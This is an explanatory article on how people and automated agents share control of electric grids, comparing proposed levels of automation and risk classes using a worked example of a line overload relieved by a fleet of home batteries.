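# Human oversight of electric grids run jointly by people and automated agents

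## How is an electric grid controlled, and what do solar and storage change?

An electric grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that carries electricity from producers to users. People and machines have shared control of grids for decades. Automatic devices correct faults and imbalances within fractions of a second, while engineers in control rooms plan, watch and give instructions over minutes, hours and days. Rooftop solar panels, batteries and other small devices now add millions of points of control, most run by software and many owned by households. Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, direct, correct or stop what an automated system does. How much oversight is possible on a grid depends on which decisions keep the power on and how quickly they must be made.

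### Balance, frequency and voltage

Most conventional power stations make electricity by turning a heavy rotor. All the rotors on one alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, the number of times per second that the current swings back and forth. This is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. The wires store almost no energy, so when a million people switch on a kettle and no power station adds steam or water to its turbine, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning rotors. They slow down, and the frequency falls. When demand drops below supply, they speed up, and the frequency rises.

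NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body responsible for the reliability of North America's grids, compares frequency to the water level in a set of linked tanks. The level is the same throughout, and it drops when customers draw more than the pumps put in. Any device on the grid can therefore detect an imbalance between supply and demand across the whole system by measuring frequency at its own terminals, without receiving a message. Much of grid control relies on this.

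Small frequency deviations happen all the time and do no harm. Large ones are dangerous because equipment tolerates only a narrow range. If a power shortage lowers the frequency too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) must routinely keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, and in normal conditions it aims to stay within 0.2 Hz, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*.

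Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place on a grid. Two streets on the same grid share a frequency, but one may have too high a voltage at noon, when its solar panels export power, and the other too low a voltage in the evening, when electric cars and heat pumps draw heavily at the end of a long line. Engineers correct voltage partly with reactive power, which is current that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric or magnetic fields inside equipment. It does no net work, but it raises or lowers the local voltage. Generators can supply or absorb reactive power, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) buys this service from them, as its *Guide to Ancillary Services in the National Electricity Market* (2023) describes.

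### What a system operator does

A system operator is the organisation responsible for keeping a grid secure, including the staff in its control room. It does not have to own any of the equipment; NESO, for example, owns no pylons or cables. NESO's forecasters predict demand minute by minute from the weather, previous years' curves and big television events, according to its *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* Generators and other companies submit prices for producing or using more or less power. The balancing team picks the cheapest changes that will match the forecast, then instructs the companies to make them. The staff also hold enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source on the system. They can't directly see generation on local networks, including rooftop solar, so they have to estimate it.

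The job looks much the same in the United States. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists nine kinds of task, from dispatching generators and holding reserves to restoring the system after a disturbance. Operators monitor and control the grid remotely, with software that estimates conditions where meters are missing and tests what would happen if the next line or generator failed. Cassiadoro and colleagues also draw on decades of control-room experience to list the conditions a new tool must meet before operators will accept it, such as letting them take manual control when it malfunctions.

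NESO's control room faced several problems at once in the week of 22 June 2026. Dyke's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* lists low wind, reduced availability of gas generation, high demand in extreme heat, adverse flows on the cables to neighbouring countries and bottlenecks in the network. Staff deployed reserves, called on customers who could shift their demand, traded with neighbouring operators and issued instructions for the cross-border cables. Frequency fell to 49.66 Hz at its lowest, which is outside the range NESO aims for but above the statutory floor of 49.5 Hz and well above 48.8 Hz, where customers can start to lose supply. Dyke is NESO's director of system operations and wrote before NESO had finished analysing the week, so his account of how well staff coped is provisional. The frequency figures are more reliable because they come from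 second-by-second records.

### The layers of control

People made those decisions over minutes and hours, while automatic devices corrected the frequency every second. In *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe how these layers work together. For each control loop, engineers assume that the faster loops have already settled, so they can design it separately.

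When an electrical fault knocks out a large generator, protection relays detect the abnormal conditions and trigger circuit breakers that cut off the damaged part, usually in less than 50 milliseconds. The rotors of the remaining generators give up some of their energy and slow down. Their inertia slows the fall in frequency, which gives the governors time to act. A governor controls a generator's speed, much like cruise control in a car. When it senses the fall in frequency, it lets more steam or water into the turbine. A typical governor would change the generator's output by its full capacity for a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, and by proportionately less for a smaller error.

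Governors stop the fall, but they don't bring frequency back to normal. That is the work of automatic generation control (AGC), software in the control centre that sends raise and lower signals to selected plants. On a grid with several operators, AGC steers by a number called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, it is

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

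where B, a negative number in megawatts (MW) per tenth of a hertz, stands for the area's share of the duty to support frequency. NERC works through an example. An area with a B of −50 has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is taking in 310 MW, and frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW, the second adds 5 MW, and the result is −5 MW: the area should generate 5 MW *more*, even though frequency is already high. A dispatcher who looked only at the frequency would have turned plants down. American control centres redo this sum at least every six seconds. In Australia the AGC signals go out every four seconds, according to the Australian Energy Regulator.

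| Layer | When it acts | What it does | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Usually within 50 milliseconds | Disconnect faulty equipment | A machine on the spot, using settings that engineers chose beforehand |
| Automatic frequency response | From under a second to about a minute | Stops a fall or rise in frequency | A machine on the spot, from its own frequency measurement |
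| Automatic generation control | Signals every few seconds, with effects over roughly 30 seconds to 20 minutes | Returns frequency, and exchanges with neighbours, to target | A machine in the control centre, while dispatchers watch and add manual adjustments |
| Dispatch | Every five minutes in Australia and in US markets, for half-hour periods in Britain | Sets the output of each plant at the lowest cost | Software calculates the targets in Australia and the US, and staff supervise it; in Britain staff choose among the offers |
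| Day-ahead scheduling | From days to hours ahead | Settles which plants will be running | Software selects plants from bids and forecasts, and staff can order extra plants on for security |

In the first two layers, people contribute only before the event, by designing the device and choosing its settings. At the other end of the table, a person has hours to disagree with the software. Dispatch is slow enough for either people or software to make the choices. Britain's staff choose among offers, while Australia and the US leave the calculation to an optimisation program. The split between person and machine in dispatch is therefore at least partly a choice about how to run a market.

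### Solar panels and three kinds of storage

*A Reference Model for Distribution Grid Control in the 21st Century* (Taft, Kristov and De Martini, 2015) sets out the assumptions behind this arrangement: large central plants follow instructions, there is essentially no storage, and local networks carry power one way to customers whose demand is fairly predictable. Solar panels and cheap storage undermine all of these assumptions. The sizes and times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for common installations. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousandth of a megawatt, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that one kilowatt delivers in an hour.

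| Resource | Typical size | How fast it responds | How long it lasts | Usual owner | Who can command it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar with its inverter | 3–10 kW on a house, hundreds of kW on a large roof | Under a second to a few seconds | As long as the sun shines | Household, business or leasing company | The owner; a network company or an outside manager where a rule or contract allows it |
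| Battery | About 5 kW and 5–15 kWh in a home, tens to hundreds of MW at a grid site | Under a second | About one to four hours at full power | Household, or a power company or investor | At home, the owner or a company under contract; at a grid site, the owner's staff and software, on the system operator's instructions |
| Pumped hydro | Hundreds of MW to a few thousand MW | Seconds if already spinning, minutes from standstill | About six to twenty hours | Utility or generating company | Plant staff and AGC, on the system operator's instructions |
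| Thermal storage | 1–5 kW for a home water heater or heat pump, around 100 MW for a solar plant with molten salt | Seconds for a heating element, minutes for a heat pump | An hour or so in a building's fabric, several hours in a tank or in salt | Household or building owner, or a power company | The occupant, through a thermostat or timer; a utility or outside manager under contract; plant staff at a large site |

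Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into alternating current in step with the grid. A customer who has panels and also buys electricity is called a prosumer. Prosumers rarely make operating decisions. The inverter follows settings that determine when it disconnects, how it reacts to frequency and how much reactive power it supplies. It can reduce its output at any time but can increase it only if it has been producing less than the panels allow. Inverters have no rotor, so a grid that replaces turbines with solar loses inertia unless the inverters imitate it, which NERC says they do "to varying degrees of success". With less inertia, frequency changes faster after a fault, and the automatic layers of control have less time to respond.

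Batteries are the quickest of the four. A British service called Dynamic Containment, launched in 2020, responds within half a second. Australia opened a market for one-second response in October 2023, and Energy-Storage.news' *‘Highly attractive’ revenues forecast in Australia’s new Very Fast ancillary services opportunity* reported a consultancy's forecast that battery owners would earn significantly more there than from other services. But batteries run out. Energy discharged at five o'clock is no longer available at seven, so a battery's controller has to track its charge and consider what the grid may need later in the evening. The controller of a gas plant with a steady fuel supply doesn't have to do this.

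Pumped hydro fits the older arrangement best because the plants are few and large, and their staff are used to taking instructions. A plant pumps water to an upper reservoir when power is plentiful and lets it run back through turbines when power is short. Xie and colleagues put pumped hydro at 96% of the world's storage capacity, but large batteries have since cut that share sharply.

Thermal storage in a home usually shifts electricity demand, by heating a tank or cooling the house early, rather than giving electricity back. Utilities in the US already pay customers to let them cycle air conditioners and water heaters at peak times. How far utilities can go depends on what temperatures the occupants will tolerate, so occupants have a stake in the decision that the neighbours of a pumped-hydro plant don't have.

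### From a few plants to many owners

These small generators, storage units and controllable loads on local networks are called distributed energy resources. They are being added at about the same rate as large plants. *Quantifying the power grid hosting capacity gained by coordinating distributed solar* (Nair, Vahid Ghavidel and Annaswamy, 2026) cites a forecast of 262 gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) of new distributed resources between 2023 and 2027, against 272 gigawatts of new large-scale ones. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) expects their effect on markets, planning and operations to grow along with their share of the total.

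Software could coordinate devices in a million households, which no control room could do by telephone, and the gain could be large. Nair and colleagues simulated a standard test network in which a program adjusted solar inverters, batteries, heat pumps and car chargers every five minutes. With modest numbers of the other devices in place, the network could accept solar equal to 83% of its peak demand before it had voltage or overload problems, compared with 48% when the same devices ran without coordination. With another mix of devices, coordination raised the share of homes that could have a heat pump from 9% to 55%. The simulation used a simplified network and provides little evidence about whether real owners would sign up or real devices would respond to commands as intended. The results explain why network companies want a way to control equipment they don't own.

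Taft and colleagues describe ways to coordinate distributed energy resources. The local network company can send a command straight to a device, for example telling an inverter to supply reactive power. It can also send a price or schedule, and the device then responds by its own rules, so nobody controls it directly. Or the signal can pass through an aggregator, a company that controls many of these resources on their owners' behalf. For example, an aggregator might contract with thousands of households to use their water heaters, then sell the combined reduction in demand to the system operator. In 2020, US federal regulators ordered the wholesale markets to admit such pooled resources.

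A virtual power plant is a fleet of devices coordinated to act like one power station. Ten thousand 5 kW home batteries discharging together at the evening peak can supply 50 MW for an hour or two. Usage varies, and Xie and colleagues say that a virtual power plant typically owns its equipment, while an aggregator may own none. The fleet adds a layer of decisions to the old scheme. Its manager earns money in the wholesale market, but the power flows through local wires that the system operator has traditionally been unable to monitor. A profitable instruction to the fleet could overload those wires. Xie and colleagues conclude that the aggregator, the local network company and the system operator need a common framework for exchanging information and control signals.

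### Words for shared control

In *Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations for Energy Systems*, Lew, Boring and Ulrich (2022) expect this to go further, with autonomous agents buying and selling power for utilities, individuals and intermediaries. They call the result a mixed-initiative paradigm. In mixed-initiative control, people and automated agents can each start, take over or hand back a task. For example, software might run a virtual power plant's batteries on an ordinary day, and an engineer might take over during a storm and later hand control back to the software.

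Two narrower terms describe a person's role in a single action. In a human-in-the-loop system, the machine does not act until a person approves. For example, a control-room program might work out how to relieve an overloaded line, show the operator the switching steps and wait for approval. Koster et al. see a growing need for decision support at the transmission operator TenneT, where congestion is becoming more frequent and safety margins narrower, though a tool that only gives advice leaves the action to the operator. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. AGC works this way, sending signals every few seconds without waiting for approval. A dispatcher who dislikes the result can adjust the plants by hand.

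In 2015, Taft and colleagues judged that local networks were becoming too fast for human-in-the-loop operation. Lew and colleagues think that handing decisions to AI "is likely the only option" when they must be made in between a microsecond and a second, because a person at a screen would complacently agree when prompted and might still answer too late. They would have people and machines work together on slower jobs such as forecasting and maintenance, and would set the degree of oversight for each kind of equipment by the harm it could do.

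## What levels of human oversight have been proposed?

Lew and colleagues propose the least oversight for home solar panels, home batteries and electric cars, which they call nano-scale devices. Each device costs little and its failure has little effect on the grid, so they think a single installation needs minimal regulation. It can charge and discharge by itself within a few high-level safety rules, and it should have ordinary protections such as a current limit.

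Lew and colleagues want regulators to pay more attention when software runs many devices together as a virtual power plant. They also want people to monitor these fleets and be able to take manual control. One battery switching off has no noticeable effect on the grid, but thousands acting in step can steady or disrupt it. Central coordination also creates a shared weak point, they warn, because one software fault or successful cyberattack could reach every device at once.

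The next class is small nuclear reactors, including microreactors and small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build in factories and install on site with far more automation than today's reactors have. Lew and colleagues suggest that staff could monitor and operate a fleet of them remotely, provided that each reactor can still be shut down locally. An outage would be expensive for a company or a town. They argue that a meltdown is much less likely than in older designs because the new ones rely on passive safety, in which physical effects such as natural circulation cool the reactor without pumps or operators.

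The top level covers nuclear, solar and hydro plants of around a gigawatt. A serious accident or attack at one of these is improbable but could do severe economic and environmental damage over a large area. Lew and colleagues expect such plants to adopt automation slowly and to keep "high degrees of human vigilance", much as they do now.

Their speed rule leaves decisions that take up to a second to machines, whatever the equipment. The slower jobs that people and machines share include forecasting, maintenance, cybersecurity and demand-side management, which means getting customers to shift or reduce their electricity use. In these jobs, the software monitors continuously, warns staff of possible trouble and prepares analyses, while people interpret the results and decide.

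### An overload at 6 p.m.

To compare this scheme with others, suppose that at 5:40 p.m. a forecast shows that the high-voltage line feeding a town will carry 108 MW at 6 p.m., against a limit of 100 MW. The town has 4,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, which an aggregator runs as a virtual power plant. If the batteries discharge at 10 MW, half of their combined power, the line will carry only about 98 MW. The engineer in the network company's control room could also reroute power by opening and closing switches, or pay a power station in the town to produce more. A person or a program has to choose among these options within twenty minutes.

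Under the risk classes, no single battery needs human attention, but the fleet needs a human supervisor who can take over. Lew and colleagues don't say who should employ the supervisor. The aggregator's staff can stop the batteries, while the network company's engineer knows the state of the line. The speed rule is more helpful: using home batteries to relieve a line most resembles demand-side management, so under that rule software would predict the overload and a person would decide how to respond.

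Now suppose that a neighbouring line fails unexpectedly at 6 p.m., and the flow into the town jumps to 120 MW. The wires take several minutes to heat up enough to sag or suffer damage. That is too long for machines to make the decision under the speed rule, but it gives the engineer little time to read an analysis. Lew and colleagues have no rule for decisions that allow seconds or minutes, which make up much of a control room's urgent work.

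### Ten levels and four functions

Older schemes start with the decision rather than the equipment. The best known is a scale of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) notes that researchers have long used the scale to compare automated systems with autonomous ones. The table paraphrases the usual modern wording and applies each level to the overloaded line.

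| Level | What the machine does | What happens at 5:40 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | The engineer notices the rising flow, works out a remedy and telephones the aggregator |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists every switch, power station and fleet that could relieve the line |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shows the three cheapest |
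| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends discharging the batteries at 10 MW |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The engineer clicks "approve" and the batteries start |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The batteries start at 5:50 unless the engineer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The batteries start at once and a message appears |
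| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The engineer finds out if she opens the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | A message appears only if the fleet falls short |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The engineer gets no report and can't stop the batteries |

At levels 1 to 5 a human is in the loop, since nothing happens without the engineer. At levels 6 and 7 she is on the loop, watching what the system does. From level 8 upwards she is hardly watching, because she may not know there is anything to look at.

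The scale does not account for how much time a person has to respond. At level 6, a veto period of ten minutes would let the engineer check how much charge the batteries hold and whether the town will need it later in the evening. A veto period of two seconds also counts as level 6, but in practice she would learn of the decision after it had taken effect, just as at level 7.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They pointed out that the ten levels deal mostly with choosing and acting, but machines also gather and process the information people act on. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

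On the overloaded line, sensors would collect the measurements and a program would turn them into the forecast of 108 MW. The engineer might then choose the remedy herself, but she couldn't carry it out by hand, because spending ten seconds on each of the 4,000 batteries would take about eleven hours. Any scheme that uses a fleet of small devices has to automate the last function, carrying out the remedy, almost completely, however much of the choice it leaves to people.

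Splitting up the functions also reveals a weakness in human approval that the single number doesn't show. At level 5, the engineer's control over the decision is only as good as the automated analysis before it, even though she appears to have the final say. If the forecasting program wrongly predicts a flow of 95 MW, she will never be asked for approval.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also suggested how to choose the level for each function. Designers should first consider how a level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness (her grasp of the system's present state and what it will do next), complacency and skill. They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. These tests could justify automating the forecast heavily while leaving the choice of remedy to the engineer. To apply them to a particular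 control room, a designer needs separate evidence about how its staff behave with the software.

### Six levels for a control room

Germany has a scale made specifically for grids. In July 2020 VDE, the country's association for electrical engineering, published *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* ("Systematization of autonomy levels in power system operation"), by Martin Braun and eight co-authors. A 2021 conference paper of the same title also defines six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. The table gives the 2020 definitions, with examples of functions that the more advanced German grid companies used at the time.

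| Level | Definition | Examples in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Staff read measurements, decide, and operate equipment by remote control | Calling up reserve power that arrives within minutes |
| 1: assistance | Software runs calculations in the background and either informs staff (1a) or suggests actions for them to decide on (1b) | 1a: forecasts of demand and renewable output. 1b: congestion management |
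| 2: partial automation | Staff switch on a function, which then acts without further approval | Programmed switching sequences |
| 3: conditional automation | A function starts by itself under conditions that staff defined earlier and acts without further approval | Protection relays; disconnecting customers in steps when frequency falls too low |
| 4: high automation | The grid runs itself in normal operation and during common faults, and staff step in for rare events | None |
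| 5: full automation | The grid needs no operator once people have set its goals and rules and started it | None |

Levels 4 and 5 describe a whole grid, but levels 1 to 3 describe individual functions, so one control room may have some functions at level 3 and others still at level 0. The scale therefore differs from the one for cars, because an engineer can't put a whole grid in level 3 the way a driver turns on an autopilot.

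VDE placed congestion management, which relieves overloaded lines, at level 1b. The software identifies remedies, and an operator usually gives the final approval. VDE planned to raise this function to level 3 by about 2030, at least some of the time. At level 2, an engineer might switch on a congestion controller at 5 p.m. and let it use the batteries as needed for the rest of the evening. At level 3, staff might have decided months earlier that the controller should start whenever the forecast flow exceeds 95% of the limit. Nobody would approve anything when the controller acts, so the important human decision would be choosing that threshold.

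VDE's argument for this change rests on how fully a company loads its lines. Grid companies normally leave enough spare capacity that the failure of any one line won't overload the others. VDE expects more use of a "curative" approach, in which the company leaves less spare capacity and corrects the flows immediately after a failure. The batteries would stay charged and discharge only if the neighbouring line failed. The same wires could then carry more power, and the company might avoid building some new ones. But the correction would have to happen too quickly for anyone to approve it, so a company that chooses this approach also chooses a lower degree of human oversight, even if its aim is to save money on wires.

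The batteries are on the town's local network, which may not belong to the company that owns the high-voltage line. According to VDE, one German grid company's control system does not send commands directly into another's, and the company that carries out an instruction always checks it first. For functions that involve several grid companies, VDE's medium-term target was level 2, where staff switch on the function. The network company in the example might therefore relieve the line at level 3 with its own switches, but need a person to start the process if it used batteries on another company's network.

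In 2020, local networks also had very little remote monitoring, and staff on site did most of the switching on medium-voltage networks. Control rooms ran almost none of the low-voltage networks that supply houses. VDE proposed to improve measurements first and then automate some functions. It didn't expect entire grids to reach levels 4 and 5 within ten years, but it thought that parts of local networks might reach level 4 in normal operation. Local networks might therefore be among the first to run largely without people, even though they are the least monitored today. VDE insisted on a fallback for technical failures, which could be a safe operating state, a duplicate automatic system or a trained operator who takes over.

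VDE's levels are based on the authors' knowledge of German practice, not on an experiment. They define who approves what, but they don't establish whether congestion management would be safer at level 3 than at level 1b. The roadmap also covers leading companies more than average ones. Its details may be out of date. A team was already revising both the levels and the roadmap in 2024, according to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), and VDE's programme for a May 2026 conference listed Braun as opening the event with the subject.

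### Schemes with three modes

NERC divides AI in grid operations more coarsely, into decision support, co-pilot and active control. In the ordinary sense of these terms, decision-support software would show the engineer the forecast and her options, a co-pilot would work on the overload with her, and software in active control would start the batteries itself. "Co-pilot" is the vaguest of the three. It could mean a program that drafts an instruction for her to approve, or one that handles routine overloads by itself and leaves her the difficult ones. If a company told its regulator only that it used a co-pilot, the regulator wouldn't know whether the batteries could start without anyone's approval.

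AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic control, also has three modes but defines them more precisely. In AI-assisted full human control, software can gather and combine information and perhaps help select a decision, while a person carries out every action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes this mode using almost the same four functions as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. This mode suits a few large switches better than a battery fleet, because the engineer can open a switch herself but has to leave the 4,000 separate commands to software.

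In joint decision-making, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act independently. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this requires two-way communication, so that each side has information about what the other is doing. Without it, the engineer might reroute 10 MW from the overloaded line through other lines just as the software discharges 10 MW from the batteries. The flow would fall to 88 MW, which is harmless, but the batteries would have used energy that the town might need at eight o'clock. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want the two sides to learn from each other in this mode, and suggest that to support this, the software might give specific advice that the engineer can accept, reject or change. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site, calls this mode human–AI co-learning.

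The project's descriptions of the remaining mode, full AI-based control, differ on what people would do. Politecnico di Milano calls this mode "human certified", which suggests that people test the software and approve it before use. CORDIS describes autonomous systems that rely on human supervision, so someone would be watching at 5:40. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an operator who combines simple automatic functions and ideally never has to intervene in them. In the example, she would assign the software to keep the line below 100 MW and turn to something else. If a fault occurred, the system would have to fall back to a lower level of automation and give people detailed control. For the fleet, this might mean being able to stop the batteries on one street as well as all 4,000 together.

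Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't think one division of work suits every situation, and they want companies to introduce the modes gradually. The GridOptions tool in TenneT's control room offers only the assisted mode, and they would explore the others only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and able to explain its suggestions. According to CORDIS, by September 2025 the project had prepared 62 indicators, including measures of workload and trust, and 12 scenarios for testing its systems. Such tests could eventually show which mode handles an overload best, which the definitions alone can't do.

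### Where the schemes disagree

"Level 3" means something different in almost every scheme. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software narrows the options to a few and the engineer does the rest, while on VDE's it starts by itself, without approval. Gamer and Isaksson, researchers at the equipment maker ABB, proposed six levels for industry in general. At their level 3, the system takes control in certain situations while people confirm its solutions or act as a fallback. *MOSAAIC* (2025), a paper on creative work with AI, cites a list by Morris and colleagues on which level 3 is a "collaborator". A network company that ordered "level 3 control" of the batteries without naming a scale might receive software that waits for approval or acts without it.

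The schemes also differ on where a person's role changes from active to passive. Gamer and Isaksson put the change between their levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the person remains in active control at all times, and from level 3 she has a passive role at most. On the ten-level scale, the biggest change for the engineer comes between levels 5 and 6, where her silence starts to count as consent. VDE's level 2 is hard to classify as active or passive. The engineer herself decides to switch on the congestion controller at 5 p.m., before she knows about the overload, but at 5:40 it discharges the batteries without requesting her approval, possibly while she is dealing with a fault elsewhere.

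Ben Shneiderman's 2022 framework, described in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. All of the scales above assume instead that a person loses control as the machine gains autonomy. For example, two battery controllers might both act first and inform the engineer afterwards. One lets her set the maximum flow, keeps a fifth of the charge in every battery, displays its reasons and stops at a single click. The other has a fixed limit and no stop button. Both would be at level 7 of the ten-level scale, but she has far more control over the first. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act and related research, supports this distinction by naming transparent models and interfaces with plenty of feedback as conditions for people to take control properly.

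The scales also work poorly when several people have different rights over the same machine. In the example, the aggregator's staff might have software at level 7, which starts the batteries and tells them about it. The network company's engineer might be at level 1 for the same batteries, since all she can do is telephone. A householder whose battery is draining might get no notice and no veto, which from her side looks like level 10. The discharge therefore has no single level unless someone specifies whose oversight is meant. VDE addresses part of this problem by urging the companies involved to agree on a common minimum level of automation. That would help the companies work together, but it wouldn't settle what the householder may refuse.

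### Do the risk classes hold up?

The risk classes proposed by Lew and colleagues have an important advantage over these scales because they specify how much oversight a piece of equipment *ought* to have. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how much a machine does without recommending a level for any particular job. The risk classes are also practical, because nobody can watch a million batteries individually, and people have limited attention for the equipment that could black out a region. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's advice to consider the consequences of a wrong decision also supports matching oversight to risk.

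The support for the classes is thin, however. Lew and colleagues argue from analogy and give no grid data on how often each kind of equipment fails, how much damage the failures cause or whether human supervision reduces it. To warn against trusting machines too much, they cite the computer system that the London Ambulance Service introduced in October 1992 to dispatch several hundred ambulances. The system sent several vehicles to some places and neglected others. The service returned to partly manual dispatch the next day, and the system failed completely within eight days. Lew and colleagues cite a source that blames it for as many as 46 deaths. To show that automation can also succeed, they cite companies such as Uber, whose software matched 3.5 million drivers with 93 million monthly users.

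The ambulance case is a reasonable comparison for a virtual power plant, since both use software to direct many scattered units. It supports the demand for manual control, because dispatchers could take over when the system failed. But they could do so because they had dispatched ambulances by hand until that week, and nobody has ever dispatched 4,000 home batteries that way. Manual control of a fleet has to mean something else, such as stopping all the batteries or returning them to their owners' settings, and Lew and colleagues don't say which. Most of the causes they list for the London failure also arose while the system was being built, too early for a control room supervisor to prevent them. These include a low bidder without the necessary skills, inadequate hardware, poor testing and a fault that gradually used up the computer's memory.

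The classes also don't cover the whole grid. Lew and colleagues describe thermal storage and pumped hydro in their abstract as increasingly useful to the grid, but they never assign thermal storage to a class. A home water heater would fit in the same class as the home battery, but a 100 MW solar plant that stores heat in molten salt wouldn't fit anywhere. Pumped hydro plants fall into the top class if they are large enough to count as gigawatt-scale hydro, but many produce only a few hundred megawatts. Grid batteries of 50 or 300 MW, most wind farms and most gas plants also have no class. The middle class contains only small reactors, and the reasons for its lighter supervision, such as passive safety, are specific to reactors.

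Even for reactors, the class is more an aspiration than current practice. In *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, Agarwal (2023) argues that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on automation implicitly limits designers, especially for reactors meant for remote places. He presents six levels of reactor automation that are closer to those in other industries, partly because new reactors need low operating costs to compete. This supports the prediction that developers will want remote, lightly staffed fleets, but it doesn't show that such fleets would be safe. Agarwal works at Idaho National Laboratory, as do Boring and Ulrich, so his agreement with them isn't independent.

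Lew and colleagues are also inconsistent about human vigilance. They call it "misguided" to keep operators constantly watching a microreactor that has proved it can run by itself. If no action is required 99.9% of the time, which is all but about nine hours a year, they say the result is "a superficial level of vigilance". They compare the ideal operator to a computer system administrator, whose job is to keep the system available, not to watch it constantly. But if long periods without action make people inattentive, the same should be true at a gigawatt-scale plant that runs smoothly, where Lew and colleagues rely on vigilance the most. The larger possible damage there is a good reason to want an alert operator, but it doesn't make the operator more alert.

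Their two rules can also conflict. When frequency falls too low, automatic devices on the German grid can disconnect up to half of all demand in steps, and VDE lists this among the functions that need no approval. Few actions on a grid have greater consequences, so the risk classes would suggest close human supervision, but the speed rule would leave the decision to machines, as German grid companies have done. Lew and colleagues don't explain which rule should take priority. In such a case, people have to contribute beforehand, when engineers decide which customers the devices will disconnect and at what frequency.

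The most serious problem with the classes is that a device can move from one to another without any physical change. At noon, a home battery storing solar power for its owner needs almost no oversight. At 5:40 it joins 3,999 others in a virtual power plant that needs a human supervisor. If the aggregator signed up 200,000 such batteries, they could produce a gigawatt, as much as the plants in the top class. Lew and colleagues distinguish single devices from fleets, but they don't divide fleets by size.

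The rules for a single device can even limit what the fleet can do. Lew and colleagues say that a home storage device should be smart enough not to feed power back into the grid. They may be thinking of power cuts, when a live wire could injure a repair crew. Taken literally, the rule would stop the batteries from exporting power, so they could help the line only by supplying their owners' houses.

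Batteries can act in step even if no aggregator has combined them into a virtual power plant. Lew and colleagues expect households to respond to changing electricity prices. If the price drops at 9 p.m., thousands of separately owned batteries might all start charging within seconds. The same could happen if one manufacturer gave all its inverters the same setting. Each device would still belong to the least risky class, and nobody would be responsible for supervising their combined effect.

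The classes would work better if they depended on how much power a single instruction or error can shift at once. A 5 kW battery that acts alone would still need little oversight. A shared price signal, a 100 MW molten-salt plant and a fleet of 20,000 batteries would belong in similar classes, because each can shift about 100 MW. The classes would also have to depend on location. Ten megawatts hardly affect a national grid's frequency, but they determine whether the line into the town stays within its limit at 6 p.m. The fleet could reasonably run unattended on a mild afternoon, when the line is at half its capacity, but need an engineer's approval or a well-tested automatic limit two hours later.

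## How can people govern decisions made too fast for them?

When a grid loses a large generator, frequency starts to fall at once. A short formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

fall in frequency, in hertz per second = ΔP × f0 ÷ (2 × H × S)

ΔP is the generation lost, f0 is the normal frequency, and S is the combined rating of everything supplying the grid, including solar panels and batteries, which have no rotors. H, the inertia constant, is the energy stored in the grid's rotors at normal speed, divided by S. An H of 5 seconds means the rotors hold enough energy to replace the full output of all those sources for five seconds. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy.

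Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an H of 5 seconds loses generation equal to 5% of S. The formula gives 0.05 × 50 ÷ (2 × 5), or 0.25 Hz per second, so frequency would drop by 1 Hz in four seconds. If solar panels and batteries replace enough turbines, S stays the same but the rotors hold less energy. If H falls to 2 seconds, the same loss gives 0.625 Hz per second, and frequency drops by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

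| Frequency reached | Time with H = 5 s | Time with H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz, the edge of the range that Europe's fast reserves cover | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |
| 49.0 Hz, a fall of 1 Hz | 4 s | 1.6 s |
| 48.8 Hz, where British customers can start to lose supply | 4.8 s | 1.9 s |

The 49.8 Hz figure comes from the *System Defence Plan* (2022) of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. Below that frequency, the plan relies on protection schemes that engineers set up beforehand.

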